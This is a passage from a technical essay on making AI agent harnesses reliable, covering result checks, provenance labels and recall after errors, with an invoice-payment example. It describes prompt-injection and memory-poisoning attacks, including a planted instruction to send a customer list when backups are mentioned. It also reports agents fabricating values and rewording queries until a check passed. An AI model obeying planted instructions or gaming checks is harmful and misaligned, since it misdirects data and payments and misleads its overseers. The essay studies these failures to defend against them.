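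When the retried step is an action, the best check is to look at the outcome itself, such as the bank's record of a payment that timed out. *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026) compared agents' final reports with the true state of the system they had acted on. Giving agents a way to check that state reduced false reports of success or failure across 144 matched pairs of runs. One GPT model showed no improvement because its reports already avoided unsupported claims.

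### Advice and enforcement

When a check fails, the harness can warn the model or withhold the result. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* compares these options using a system called SilentGuard. Its experiments cover a closely related problem, tool results that are wrong but come with no error message.

Seven open models had to count how many of the 400 records in a catalogue met two or three conditions. The researchers built faults into the catalogue's server so that, for example, it ignored one condition and returned a count that was too high. The response still had status 200, and repeating the request gave the same wrong number.

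SilentGuard detects faults such as ignored query conditions by sending extra queries. Suppose 120 records are tumour samples. The number that passed quality control plus the number that did not must equal 120. If the server ignores the quality-control condition, it returns 120 for both counts, and the total of 240 reveals the fault.

The table shows how often models gave a wrong count when the server had a fault.

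| Response to a failed check | Wrong answers, average | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 74.0% | 32–87% |
| Warning | 70.1% | 19–87% |
| Warning, and permission to say the count cannot be determined | 18.2% | 0–59% |
| Harness withholds the count | 1.7% | 0–4% |

In tests with an earlier version of the check, warnings lowered the models' average stated confidence from 1.00 to 0.43, but the models still reported the doubtful count in 64.4% of the runs with a warning. They seem to give a number by default unless told they may decline.

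Three newer models from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family followed the same general pattern, with wrong answers falling from 70.2% to 0.5% when the harness withheld the count. The effect of a warning alone varied widely. Wrong answers fell from 89.4% to 11.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol but rose slightly, from 59.0% to 63.2%, for GPT-5.6 Luna. A company that relied on warnings would have to test them again with every new model.

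### How SilentGuard decides

The harness releases a result that passes its checks on the first call or on a single retry. If the retry also fails, the harness either withholds the result or releases it with a warning, depending on how often the failed check is likely to be wrong.

Some checks are exact, like the sum above, and SilentGuard treats their false-alarm rate as zero. It learns others from past fault-free responses, such as a rule that prices are always positive. A learned rule that held in all *n* past examples could still fail on a correct result, so SilentGuard uses the rule of succession again to estimate its false-alarm rate as 1/(n + 2). When a check fails, SilentGuard withholds the result if the estimated rate is 1% or less and otherwise only warns. A learned rule therefore needs 98 examples before it can block a result. No learned rule in the experiments had more than 52,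 so all of them produced warnings.

Hiding the failed value also matters. In a variant that accepted only verified counts but left failed ones visible, 8.8% of answers were wrong. In about half of those cases, the agent had kept changing its query until one passed, then reported that query's count.

The harness should also make clear when it is withholding something. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), agents invented values in 35.2% of runs when a tool returned misleading partial data, compared with 16.0% when it returned an explicit denial. If the company withholds an account number, the matching step should receive a message that the number was withheld, not an empty field.

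### The price of withholding

SilentGuard mostly prevents wrong answers by giving no answer. When the server had a fault, correct answers fell from 16.4% to 2.4%. If a quarter of tasks involve a fault, SilentGuard answers 67% of all tasks, and 3.3% of those answers are wrong. Without it, the models answer 90%, and 24.6% of those are wrong. For every hundred tasks, SilentGuard loses three or four right answers and avoids about twenty wrong ones.

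That is an excellent tradeoff for payments, but it depends on the check detecting the fault. On six new kinds of fault, which the researchers designed after finishing the system, wrong answers fell only from 61.1% to 24.5%, and correct ones fell from 38.9% to 19.0%. A server that gives consistent wrong answers to every query, including the extra ones, passes the check almost every time.

Trying to repair the result can be worse than withholding it. Another variant recalculated the count by a different route and marked it as verified, but on the new faults, 49 of these verified counts were wrong. The re-check formula assumes that redoing the step gives the right result, so a company whose second readings are often wrong should add the expected loss from those errors to r.

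### Warnings that list alternatives

Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026), in *Outcome Monitors*, make the best case for warnings. Their system learns what normal tool results look like. When a result breaks a pattern, the system passes it on with a notice that names the problem and lists other tools the agent could use. The agent can ignore the notice.

On difficult tasks from ToolMaze, a benchmark of multi-step workflows with deliberate tool faults, notices that included a list of tools raised the share of tasks completed from 10.9% to 28.1% across four models. In a separate test, notices without the list did no better than no notice, and restoring the list raised completion by 11.4 points.

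Outcome Monitors did little in the SilentGuard experiments, leaving 72.2% of answers wrong. Differences between the tasks can explain why the SilentGuard and ToolMaze results differ. In most SilentGuard runs, a wrong but plausible count broke none of the learned patterns, so the agent rarely got a notice. The catalogue also had no other tool that could supply the right number. In ToolMaze, the faults were easier to detect and the agents usually had at least two useful alternatives.

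The monitor's main limit is detection. It caught about 46% of faults modelled on the incidents in Wu's assistant, and only 22% of those hidden inside plausible text. Warnings can also do harm. On tasks without faults, after false notices, the agent succeeded five times where the unaided agent had failed, and failed five times where the unaided agent had succeeded.

A provenance tag that reads "from the backup model" will probably be more useful if it includes a next step, such as a tool that looks up the account in the supplier register.

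### Why an origin tag cannot justify the same response

SilentGuard withholds a count because of evidence that this particular count is wrong. A "fallback" tag only means that an error is more likely, and most readings with that tag are still right.

In SilentGuard's control experiments, blocking the results an AI judge distrusted still left 70.8% of answers wrong when the judge saw only the request and the response. That fell to 6.1% when the judge also saw the results of the extra queries.

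The harness should therefore use the tag to determine whether to run a check, and use the outcome to determine whether to withhold the result. Ordinary code can do both. A model left to act on the tag itself may use the doubtful reading anyway, as most models did with the doubtful counts. None of these experiments tested origin tags, so this is an inference from tool failures. It seems safe for the invoice company because the rule needs only a few lines of code and doesn't depend on which model reads the tag.

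### Actions that can and cannot be undone

The company might record the backup's reading in its own accounts before it pays. A mistake there costs perhaps €20 to correct. The expected saving from a re-check is 0.03 × 0.8 × 15, or €0.36, far less than the cost of the check. For the payment, the expected saving is almost €24. The harness can therefore record the reading in the accounts without a check and run the check just before the payment.

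*MemTX* (2026) describes a similar design for agents' memories. An agent can use reversible tools freely, but the software blocks an irreversible action, such as a refund, while the belief it is based on is still tentative. Morrison's draft also requires more evidence for actions with outside effects.

Deciding which actions are reversible takes some care. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort agents' tools into five classes, from R0 for tools that only read to R4 for those that disclose information to outsiders or that the system doesn't recognise. They count an action as exactly reversible only if it meets three conditions:

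- The system has a full record of the previous state.
- The agent's user can restore that state without anyone else's help.
- No outsider has seen the change or acted on it.

A bank transfer fails the third condition as soon as the money arrives, even if the supplier would return it. Many cases are less clear. When one of the paper's authors rated 148 tools, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions, only 75 of the ratings matched the draft labels.

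Asking a person to approve every risky action also takes a lot of time. Waghmare and Sufi applied their rules to 1,209 recorded runs with no attacker, and the gate would have triggered 1,904 approval requests. If the purpose is only to catch misreadings, the invoice company could limit these requests to payments that rest on fallback, old or retried results. But approvals that protect against attackers should not depend on the origin of a reading.

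A gate is also useful after a check raises an alarm. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) studied agents that were falsely accused of mistakes and often damaged correct work to "fix" it. A gate held back deletions and reversals until the agent cited evidence or the user confirmed a second time, which cut this overcorrection by about 72%. The invoice company's check wrongly flags 5% of correct readings. If an agent responded by cancelling correct payments, a false alarm would cost far more than the €5 in the formula.

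### When an outage floods the queue

The formula treats each result separately and assumes the company can always run one more check. This assumption fails when a single cause changes the origin of every result.

Suppose the company receives 1,000 invoices a day and its staff can re-check 100. The backup model usually reads 50 a day, so staff can check them all. Then the primary model is unavailable for two days, and the backup reads all 2,000 invoices. Staff check 200 of them, leaving 1,800. Once the primary returns, the usual 50 backup readings take up half of each day's checks. Staff can use the other 50 for the backlog, which takes 36 days to clear.

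If the re-check is a rerun on the primary model, all 2,000 must wait until the outage ends, and they may then overload the service again. Brooker (2022), in *Will circuit breakers solve my problems?*, warns that overload often triggers retries, which make the overload worse. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures* uses the term "cascading failure" for a failure that grows through this kind of feedback.

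Dropping the checks until the queue clears, while the backup reads every invoice, would lead to about 30 wrong payments per thousand invoices, at a cost of €30,000.

For invoices that can wait, it is better not to use the backup. The company can keep accepting scans and store them until the primary returns, much as AWS's *REL05-BP01 Implement graceful degradation to transform applicable hard dependencies into soft dependencies* suggests queuing database writes while the main database is down. Each invoice then needs one call instead of two, and the primary's reading is reliable enough to use without a re-check. The company should send the stored scans gradually to avoid overloading the recovering service.

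Some suppliers will need payment that day. The backup can read their invoices, and staff can use their 100 checks on the invoices where a mistake would cost the most. They should compare the account numbers with those on earlier payments, since that doesn't require the primary model.

This works only if the harness detects the outage early. Amazon tracks the rate of retries across its systems and raises an alarm when they become frequent. The invoice company could use its tags to track the share of fallback readings, and switch from re-checking them to holding them as soon as that share rises well above its usual 5%.

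## Carrying trust through a chain of calls

To decide whether to pay or re-check, the company needs the probability that a result is right. It can measure this for a single call, but a payment decision also depends on the reading and matching steps before it.

Each result therefore needs its own tag, which describes the call that produced it, and an inherited label, which summarises the reliability of everything that went into the result.

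### Combining the steps of one chain

Suppose the backup model reads an invoice, and the primary model then matches it to an order and decides whether to pay. The reading is 97% reliable, and each later step does its own job correctly 99.8% of the time. The table combines these figures under three rules and applies the same rules to a chain of twenty primary-model steps.

| Rule | Backup reading, two primary steps | Twenty primary steps |
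|---|---|---|
| Worst label: the lowest figure in the chain | 0.9700 | 0.9980 |
| Product: all the figures multiplied | 0.9661 | 0.9608 |
| Error sum: 1 minus the sum of the error rates | 0.9660 | 0.9600 |

All three numbers concern the probability that every step was right. The worst label gives an upper limit, because the whole chain can't be right more often than its weakest step. The error sum gives a lower limit however the errors are related, and the chain reaches that limit only if no two steps fail on the same invoice.

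The product is exact if the steps fail independently. If the company measures each later step only on invoices where the earlier steps were right, it can multiply those figures without assuming independence.

For this invoice the choice of rule hardly matters, since every figure is well below the 0.9972 needed to pay without a re-check. In a long chain, the worst label becomes misleading. Twenty primary steps get a label of 0.998, although about 4% of such runs contain an error. Multiplying the labels of just two primary steps gives 0.996, which is already below the threshold for paying without a re-check.

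These rules also assume that an error in any step makes the final decision wrong. The matching step catches some misreadings, so the final decision may be right more often than all three steps are right together. To measure how often, the company has to record the outcomes of whole chains and group them by their tags. Until it has enough records, the error sum is the safest estimate.

### Two confirmations of one reading

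A different mistake can occur when several results support the same conclusion. Suppose one digit on an invoice is smudged, so that the total is either €1,300 or €7,300, and both are equally likely beforehand. The backup reads €7,300. Two agents then look at this reading, and each confirms the total. If the harness treats them as independent sources that are each 97% reliable, Bayes' rule gives

0.97² / (0.97² + 0.03²) = 0.9409 / 0.9418 = 0.999

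That is above 0.9972, so the company pays without a re-check. But both agents relied on the same reading, so if the reading is wrong, both agents are wrong. The true figure is still 0.97, which means 30 wrong totals per thousand instead of one.

Parent identifiers show that both confirmations trace back to the same reading, so the harness can count them as one. Ordinary code should do this and give the model only the verdict. *LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026), a benchmark that measures how labels get lost in written handoffs, found that the weakest model tested still presented 22 of 30 single-source claims as established when it had the full citation graph, but none when it had the verdict.

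Two separate readings of one scan are harder to judge, because they share only the scan. If a second backup reading repeated one in ten of the first reading's errors, two matching readings would be right 99.68% of the time in the two-outcome case, just below the threshold. The identifiers show that the readings share a scan, but the company has to measure how often a bad scan causes errors in both.

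### An algebra for lineage

Database researchers have a general method for this kind of record. In *Provenance Semirings*, Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen (2007) give each stored fact its own symbol and calculate an expression for every result. They multiply the symbols of two facts if a result needs both, and add the expressions for two derivations if either would be enough. The expressions form a commutative semiring, which is a set of values that can be added and multiplied under most of the usual rules of arithmetic but need not allow subtraction or division.

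Let *f* stand for the backup's reading, and *a* and *b* for the work of the two confirming agents. Each confirmation needs the reading, and either confirmation would be enough, so the expression for the total is

fa + fb = f(a + b)

Because *f* is a factor of the whole expression, the total depends entirely on that reading. If the second agent had used a separate reading *g*, the expression would be *fa* + *gb*, and the total would still have support if *f* were wrong.

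The same expression can serve different purposes, depending on the values that replace its symbols. Tannen (2017), in *The Semiring Framework for Database Provenance*, lists trust, access rights, prices and confidence scores among the uses. A derivation's confidence score is the product of the scores of its inputs, and a result with several derivations gets the highest of their scores. In one example, a zoologist's notes record that cats eat mice and rats, each with a score of 0.9. Another zoologist's notes record that mice are grey, with a score of 0.6, and that rats are grey, with a score of 0.8. The conclusion that cats eat something grey scores 0.54 through mice and 0.72 through rats, so it gets 0.72. Under this rule, a second confirmation can't raise the invoice total's score above that of the better confirmation.

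*Semiring Provenance for Lightweight Description Logics* (2023) explains that probabilities can't be combined tag by tag but can be calculated from a suitable record of the whole derivation. Here *fa* and *fb* each have a probability of about 0.968. Treating them as independent gives 1 − 0.032², or 0.999, the same false figure as before. The factored expression gives 0.97 × (1 − 0.002²), or 0.97.

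An expression also contains more information than a list of parents. Green and colleagues describe two query results with the same parents, *r* and *s*, but different expressions, 2*r*² + *rs* and 2*s*² + *rs*. If *s* is wrong, the first result can still be derived from *r* alone, but the second can't be derived at all. Tannen puts the overhead of keeping such records at about 30% in Orchestra, a data-sharing system that used this framework.

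Since the harness can't determine which parts of a prompt affected a model's answer, it should multiply the tags of everything in the prompt. That may make a result look less reliable than it is, but it won't hide a dependency. The harness should add the tags of two results only where ordinary code accepts either one.

Subjective logic, a method for reasoning with uncertain opinions, is useful when the company doubts the source of a tag. It divides an opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. Suppose the company buys readings from another firm and has 0.9 belief in the firm's tags, with 0.1 uncertainty. One reading's tag carries 0.97 belief and 0.03 disbelief. Discounting multiplies both by 0.9, so the company's opinion of the reading is 0.873 belief, 0.027 disbelief and 0.1 uncertainty. Simply multiplying 0.9 by 0.97 also gives 0.873, but the remaining 0.127 would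 then look like a measured error rate, when 0.1 of it is uncertainty about the firm that an audit could reduce.

### Labels that follow data through an agent

Integrity labels follow a simpler rule, that a result is no more trusted than its least trusted input. This is the Biba integrity principle, which came from work on military computers in the 1970s. Two systems from 2025, FIDES and CaMeL, apply labels to AI agents to stop prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page. Their labels record whether an attacker could have written the data, not how reliably a model read it, but a label for fallback or cached results could pass from inputs to outputs in the same way.

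*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system they built at Microsoft. FIDES gives each result the "join" of its inputs' labels, the least restrictive label that meets every input's restrictions. A result derived from both trusted and untrusted data is untrusted. If one document is open to users A, B and C and another to B, C and D, only B and C may read a text derived from both. For origin flags, the join would be the set of all the inputs' flags, so a decision based on a fallback reading and a cached account number would inherit both flags.

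Before the agent takes an action with real consequences, ordinary code compares the labels with a policy. The policy might allow a payment only if no untrusted text influenced the decision to make it. In a simple agent, one untrusted email in the conversation would block every later payment. FIDES therefore stores untrusted results in variables. The planning model receives only a variable's name, which it can pass to a tool without reading the contents.

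If the plan depends on the contents, FIDES can query a separate model that has no tools. That model might return only yes or no for whether an email contains a meeting request. A policy can accept this result because a single bit can hardly carry an attacker's instructions.

CaMeL separates the work more strictly. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that one model uses only the user's request to write a plan in a restricted form of Python, and another extracts values from untrusted data. An interpreter runs the plan, tags every value with its sources and permitted readers, and checks those tags at each tool call. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that CaMeL treats the model as a black box, so a company can use it with a closed model.

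### What the labels cost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with the 2024 model GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent, with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
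| FIDES, no checks | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

On average, hiding data in variables reduced completion from 84.3% to 60.6%, and the checks reduced it further to 50.0%. The paper's introduction reports a loss of only 6.3% from hiding data, which doesn't match these results. The checks stopped every attack, whereas 152 succeeded against the ordinary agent without them. A better model reduced the loss in completion; with OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%.

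In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) put the loss for such systems, including CaMeL, at up to 30%. They consider the usual comparison unfair because it makes the protected agent work alone while assuming that a person approves anything the ordinary agent tries to do. When they allowed no approvals and ran the agents on o3-mini, FIDES completed 50.1% of tasks and the ordinary agent 24.3%. By that measure, labels save work by showing which actions don't need a person's attention.

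Kolluri and colleagues also warn that these labels protect against attacks but not against a model's mistakes. If the backup misread one of the company's own purchase orders, the wrong number would keep its "trusted" label all the way to the payment.

### When every result ends up degraded

If labels can only get worse, a long run will almost always end with a bad one. If each step has a 5% chance of using the backup model, 64% of runs include at least one fallback result after twenty steps, and 92% do after fifty. When nearly every result carries the same label, the company can't use it to choose which ones to re-check.

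The military designers had the same difficulty with one of their policies, which lowered a program's integrity level to that of the least trusted data it had read. The program could then lose the right to change files it needed, and the only remedy was to restart it.

Labelling each value separately, as FIDES does, slows the decline. A decision then inherits the "fallback" flag only if it used the fallback reading, not whenever the same run used the backup. But every later step uses the invoice reading, so the company also needs a way to raise that reading's label.

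An independent re-check can do that, but it has to use evidence from outside the result, such as the supplier's account number in the company's register. With the check described earlier, which passes 20% of wrong readings and 95% of right ones, a backup reading that passes is 99.35% likely to be right. This is still below 99.72%, so a second check that fails independently of the first would also be worth its €2 cost. A reading that passes both is 99.86% likely to be right.

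The harness should record each check's method, time, outcome and parents, and keep the "fallback" flag, which is still true because only the estimate of reliability has changed. If the register turns out to have been out of date, the company can find every reading whose estimate depended on it and withdraw the increase in estimated reliability.

A paraphrase by a stronger model should not raise the label. If the primary model tidies up the backup's reading, its output is a primary result but contains no new evidence about the invoice, so the inherited figure stays at 97% or falls slightly. If the primary model reads the scan again and the harness compares the two readings, that is a re-check, and the new reading has the scan as its parent.

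A summary that omits a doubt can also raise a label by accident. The paper *silence is endorsement* uses the term "verification-status laundering" for a related case, in which an authorisation claim remains after the record of whether anyone verified it is lost.

A person can raise a label too. Kolluri and colleagues built an agent called Prudentia that can ask its user to endorse a piece of untrusted data. If an email contains a list of ten tasks, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions. With o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19.2 interventions, compared with 36.8 for FIDES, and completed 73.2% of tasks, compared with 75.7%. The user may misread the email, so the record should include who endorsed it and what they saw.

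### Errors that pass between agents

A reviewer agent is often not an independent check, because it works from the same plan as the agent it reviews. Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, studied how flaws pass between such roles. They ran seven agent frameworks on 150 programming tasks, all with the small model GPT-4o-mini, and obtained 1,030 usable records. In 170 of these, the code passed the functional checks but had a security flaw.

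Frameworks with several agents produced 115 of the 170 failures. In 87 of those 115, the flaw first appeared in the plan or design, before any agent wrote code. In one case, a planning agent described how to read a file named by the user but didn't restrict which folders the program could open. The next agent implemented the plan as written, and the reviewer approved it after checking that the function worked.

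Reviewers rarely flagged the flaws in the confirmed cases, partly because a flaw that a reviewer caught and fixed would not be in the final code. But the frameworks with several agents failed more often overall, in roughly 19% of runs compared with 12% for single agents, perhaps because they also generated more files.

In 107 of the 170 failures, at least three frameworks produced the same type of flaw on the same task. Bai and colleagues can't tell whether the shared model, the prompts or the tasks caused this. Whatever the cause, agreement between agents that share all three is weak evidence that they are right.

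The study did not involve fallback results. The requested model did all the work, so a harness that combined origin tags could have given all 170 failures clean labels. The researchers also chose tasks to find new kinds of failure, so 170 in 1,030 does not estimate how often silent failures occur in general.

### Tags that outlive the session

Many agents save notes in one session and use them in another, weeks later. If the software saves only the text, without its provenance tag, the agent can later treat a fallback reading as an ordinary fact. The tag can also be lost within a session when software shortens the conversation. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) addresses this problem for permissions by requiring the user's complete messages, in their original order, before an action can go ahead.

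Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, describes a web page containing an instruction to send the customer list to a certain address whenever someone mentions backups. The agent rewrites the page as a note in its own words. Weeks later, a user asks about backups, and the agent finds the note and sends the list. Untrusted text can also gain authority if a trusted tool repeats it, or if an attacker plants several copies that seem to confirm each other.

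Louck's system labels an item when the agent saves it, based on the channel it came through and never on its wording. A summary inherits the label of its sources, and a tool's output inherits the label of the data the agent gave the tool. An untrusted value can lead to a payment or similar action only if two independent trusted sources, such as an internal register and the bank, confirm it, or if the user authorises that exact action.

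Across eight models, attacks through the three routes succeeded in 68% of runs without a defence and in none with Louck's system. A defence that relied on inferred links between a memory and its sources still let 47% of attacks succeed. One weakness was that a model had to judge where each memory came from, and the defence allowed the action when the model found no clear link. The wrapper described earlier avoids that weakness because ordinary code records the parents of every call.

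The result of zero successful attacks is less surprising given that the system blocks unconfirmed actions by design and the test assumes attackers can't forge a label. Louck's experiments give better evidence on the value of raising labels. When labels couldn't be raised, the agent still resisted every attack, but its task completion fell from 96% to 77%.

Louck also tested a defence modelled on CaMeL and FIDES, and it did no better than no defence. *PerMIT* (2026) cautions that this version treated everything in memory as trusted, so the result doesn't apply to every way of using those systems. But *MemLineage* (2026) reports that FIDES loses the lineage of a derived note once the agent saves it. In that paper's test, an agent summarised an outside document in one session and saw only the summary in the next. A defence that checked only signatures wrongly let the agent send an email, while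 one that kept the summary's link to the document blocked it.

Strict labels can also block correct information. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) tested a memory system that favoured trusted sources. The system rejected a false claim from the web, but it also rejected a genuine correction from a low-trust source. For example, a supplier's new account number could arrive in a backup reading while the old one is in memory with a primary tag. The harness should re-check when the two conflict, because the fact with the better tag may be outdated.

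A stored note should also make clear what kind of statement it is. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) recommends separating raw observations, extracted facts, inferences and revised memories. "The invoice shows account 4471" is an extracted fact, while "this supplier uses account 4471" is an inference that can become false when the supplier changes banks.

### Recalling results after an error

Suppose the company discovers that the backup model's June version has been misreading one supplier's sevens as ones for the past thirty days. The backup model reads 50 invoices a day, so the tags narrow the search from 30,000 invoices to 1,500, and the supplier's name narrows it further. The company then has to find every match, decision, payment and stored note that used one of those readings.

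Tags list each output's parents, so the database also needs an index from each output to the results derived from it. The harness can follow this index forwards until it reaches results that no later step has used.

Some of these results are still correct, and some still have support. Deletion propagation, as Tannen calls it, identifies the supported ones by setting the bad input's symbol to zero and working out what remains. With *f* at zero, *f*(*a* + *b*) becomes zero, so a total that relies only on the bad reading has lost its support. *fa* + *gb* becomes *gb*, so a total with a separate good reading can be kept. If the harness stored only a list of parents, it would have to flag both totals for review.

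To complete the recall, the company also has to clear the affected entries from its caches, including copies that a gateway keeps. Fixing the model or restarting the agent isn't enough. Singh and Singhal (2026) point out that an agent can restart cleanly, retrieve the same bad memory and act on it again.

Restoring an old snapshot of the memory is simpler, but it discards every good note written since. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes memory systems that attach a source, version and time to each item when they write it, which makes later audits and rollbacks possible. If each item also records its parent identifiers, the company can remove only the notes that depended on the bad readings.

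For payments that have already gone out, the harness can only give staff a list. Staff then have to check each account number against the supplier's records and ask the bank or recipient to return any misdirected money.
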